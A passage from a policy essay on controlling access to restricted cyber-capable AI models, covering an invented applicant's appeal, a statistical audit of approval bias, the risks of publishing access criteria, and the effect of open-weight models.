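But the centres rely on federal support and must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). That relationship is presumed to encourage independent advice, but a centre that depends on Defense Department money may be reluctant to tell the department that the NSA, which belongs to it, set the wrong threshold. The Federation sees the existing ties as an advantage because the centres already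 have secure buildings and specialists, which keeps the cost of another check manageable. Drawing the assessor at random from several centres would weaken this dependence, and a sponsor outside the Defense Department would weaken it further.

### One application from start to finish

All of these designs could use the same procedure for individual applicants. The following case is invented, and its rules combine existing company practice with the checks in the previous section.

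Lena Hart works alone, looking for flaws in hospital infusion pump software. She has found one that might let an attacker change a patient's dose. The manufacturer wants proof, so she needs a restricted model to build a working attack on a pump she owns. She cannot currently apply for Anthropic's Red Team access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red, because both are for organisations. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes a scheme that would suit her better, in which many independent researchers get tools for generating attacks, under technical controls and monitoring.

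Under the published criteria, an applicant must prove her identity, have two publicly credited discoveries from the past three years, have the legal right to test the target, use a hardware security key, consent to logging, and have no record of misuse. The staff who decide on applications cannot see whether she buys anything from the developer. Hart applies on day 0.

The developer has 14 days to decide. Anthropic has the same target for Red Team access, although high demand has slowed its reviews. If the developer misses the deadline, the file goes to an outside reviewer. Without a consequence for missing it, the developer could refuse applicants by never answering, as agencies have done with requests to declassify documents, but automatic approval would be reckless.

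On day 12 Hart receives a refusal. She learns from it that she met every criterion except the one on misuse, and that the decision relied on secret evidence about an old email address of hers. She also learns that proof that someone else controlled the address in 2024 would change the decision. If the refusal had mentioned only "security concerns", she would have had nothing specific to rebut.

She appeals on day 15. The reviewer has a security clearance and works for neither the developer nor the agency that supplied the evidence. Britain's special advocates are a partial precedent. They are cleared lawyers who see secret evidence in some terrorism and immigration cases. Once they have seen it, they usually may not discuss the case with the person they represent, so that person needs to know the gist beforehand. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism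 suspects under control orders must be told enough of the case against them to answer it.

The secret file shows that a criminal used Hart's old address to buy stolen passwords in March 2024. Her records show that she let the address's domain name lapse in 2022 and that a stranger registered it a year later. On day 29 the reviewer overturns the refusal, and Hart gets access for six months, limited to her test pump. The public summary reports only that a refusal rested on mistaken identity. If the evidence had held up, the reviewer could still have arranged for a vetted team to run the model on the pump and give Hart the findings. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a similar service for the most dangerous models.

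The restriction on the model expires six months after launch. To renew it, the developer must show an outside body new tests in which the model still helps attackers much more than freely available models do. The body must be able to refuse, since the developer may want to keep the restriction for commercial reasons. But if a capability could help someone start a pandemic, the restriction should stay in force until the body has ruled, even if the ruling is late.

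A company could adopt most of this procedure on its own, but only the government can grant the reviewer a clearance. Officials could exclude a critic by withholding one. A pool of reviewers with clearances, fixed terms and randomly assigned cases would make that harder.

### An audit of 400 decisions

An auditor can learn little about favouritism from one corrected mistake, because favouritism shows up only across many decisions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer decided 400 applications in the same risk class.

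| Applicants | Applications | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's customers | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Others | 200 | 100 | 50% |

If being a customer made no difference, the 260 approvals should have split about evenly, with 130 in each group. Chance would typically shift that number by about 5, and here it is off by 30. More formally, the overall approval rate is 65%, so the standard error of the gap is

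√(0.65 × 0.35 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points.

The gap of 30 points is 6.3 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in three billion audits. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 21 to 39 points.

With only 20 applications in each group, a gap of 30 points or more would arise by chance about one time in ten. The most restricted tiers may get no more applications than that, so an auditor might have to combine several years of decisions.

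Ruling out chance does not prove favouritism, because customers may send better applications. In the following breakdown of the same 400 cases, the developer treats both groups the same.

| Evidence in the application | Customers approved | Others approved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 144 of 160 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Incomplete | 16 of 40 (40%) | 64 of 160 (40%) |

Here the whole gap comes from paperwork, so the auditor should ask why customers' paperwork was better. If the developer's sales staff helped customers fill in the forms, they were favoured before the decision, and comparing only complete applications would hide this.

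Repeat applications, which Anthropic allows after seven days, could create the same gap. If 25 unsuccessful outsiders each applied four times, they would receive all 100 refusals in their group. The developer would then have approved 100 of 125 outsiders, or 80%, the same rate as for customers who each applied once. Customers may also have a record of safe use, ask for narrower access or fall at the safer end of a broad risk class.

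The auditor could choose between these explanations by taking a random sample of files, removing anything that identifies customers and asking outside reviewers to decide them again. If the gap disappears, customer status probably influenced the original decisions. If it remains, something else in the files explains it. Comparing later misuse would help less because, if 1% of approved users misused the model, the auditor would expect only two or three cases among all 260.

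Approval rates also don't show how many people are granted access but can't use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing. Nine stated who was eligible, but seven reported nothing about use or results. Lavinda had received such an award, for 25 users. Her university required a review even of free AI tools, and it had given no substantive answer 18 days after her request. An audit should also count how many approved applicants start work, and how soon.

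### What attackers could learn

Published criteria help attackers as well as honest applicants. A criminal who knows that a developer requires a firm to have two certified testers and at least a year of registration can register a shell company and wait. Hidden checks catch people who have prepared only for the published criteria, which is presumably why OpenAI does not explain its checks.

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Access criteria should likewise require evidence that is hard to fake even for someone who has read them, such as years of publicly credited discoveries. Such evidence is still less secure than a good key, because a criminal can steal an identity or bribe a respected researcher, so some checks have to stay secret.

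The risk of publishing the access criteria depends on how much harm one attacker can do. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 50 of them attackers, and publication raises the share of attackers who get in from 2% to 4%, which admits one more attacker. If clearer rules also help another 5% of the 950 honest applicants to qualify, about 48 more of them get access. With the first section's values of 9 for harm and 1 for benefit, publication adds about 48 units of benefit and 9 of harm, so it is worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if one attacker could do more than about 48 units of harm.

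A reasonable division would be:

| Subject | Public | For the applicant | For cleared reviewers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Criteria, accepted evidence, deadlines | Any criterion the applicant failed | Signs of fraud, watch lists |
| The model's danger | Restricted types of attack, general level of ability | Nothing more | Test tasks, exact threshold, unrepaired flaws |
| Secret evidence | How often it decided a case | Its gist | Full text and sources |
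| Results | Approvals, refusals, delays and appeals by type of applicant | The applicant's own file, without secret parts | All files |

Deciding whether to publish the names of trusted partners is harder. Publishing them would help outsiders spot favours, but it would also show thieves whose accounts are worth stealing. Publishing them after six months would be a fair compromise. The cleared reviewer should be able to overrule the gatekeeper on what stays secret and order publication, because officials who classify documents have often kept too much hidden.

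### When anyone can download a similar model

In February 2026 OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* predicted that many providers would soon offer models, including open-weight ones, with strong cyber capabilities. In a later action plan, OpenAI wrote that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to remain concentrated.

In the earlier model, the acceptable risk rose from 10% to about 18% when half of the harmful applicants had a substitute. If 90% of them had one, refusing a harmful applicant would prevent only 0.9 units of harm on average, and the acceptable risk would rise to about 53%. If all of them had one, refusals would prevent no harm but would still lose the benefits of giving honest applicants access.

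*Asymmetry by Design* also recommends that developers consider wide access once open models match their own, so that as many defenders as possible adopt the tools. An applicant refused at that point may switch to a downloaded model that nobody monitors, so the developer could admit almost everyone while keeping identity checks and logs.

Two models can be equally strong at one task but not at another, so testers should compare them on the restricted tasks, with the same tools and budget. An open model that matches a restricted one at cyberattacks does not weaken the case for restricting help with biological weapons.

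Some developers could restrict open models themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests letting only credentialed researchers download models that exceed a set safety threshold but have clear scientific value, much as UK Biobank shares health data with approved researchers. This would gain time, but a single leaked copy would end the restriction, and developers who disagreed could ignore it.

Gatekeepers would also gain from rules against open models, because a free equivalent takes business from a company that sells restricted access and influence from an agency that controls it. Some open models may be dangerous enough to justify such rules, but people who wouldn't benefit from the rules should run the tests used to decide which ones are.
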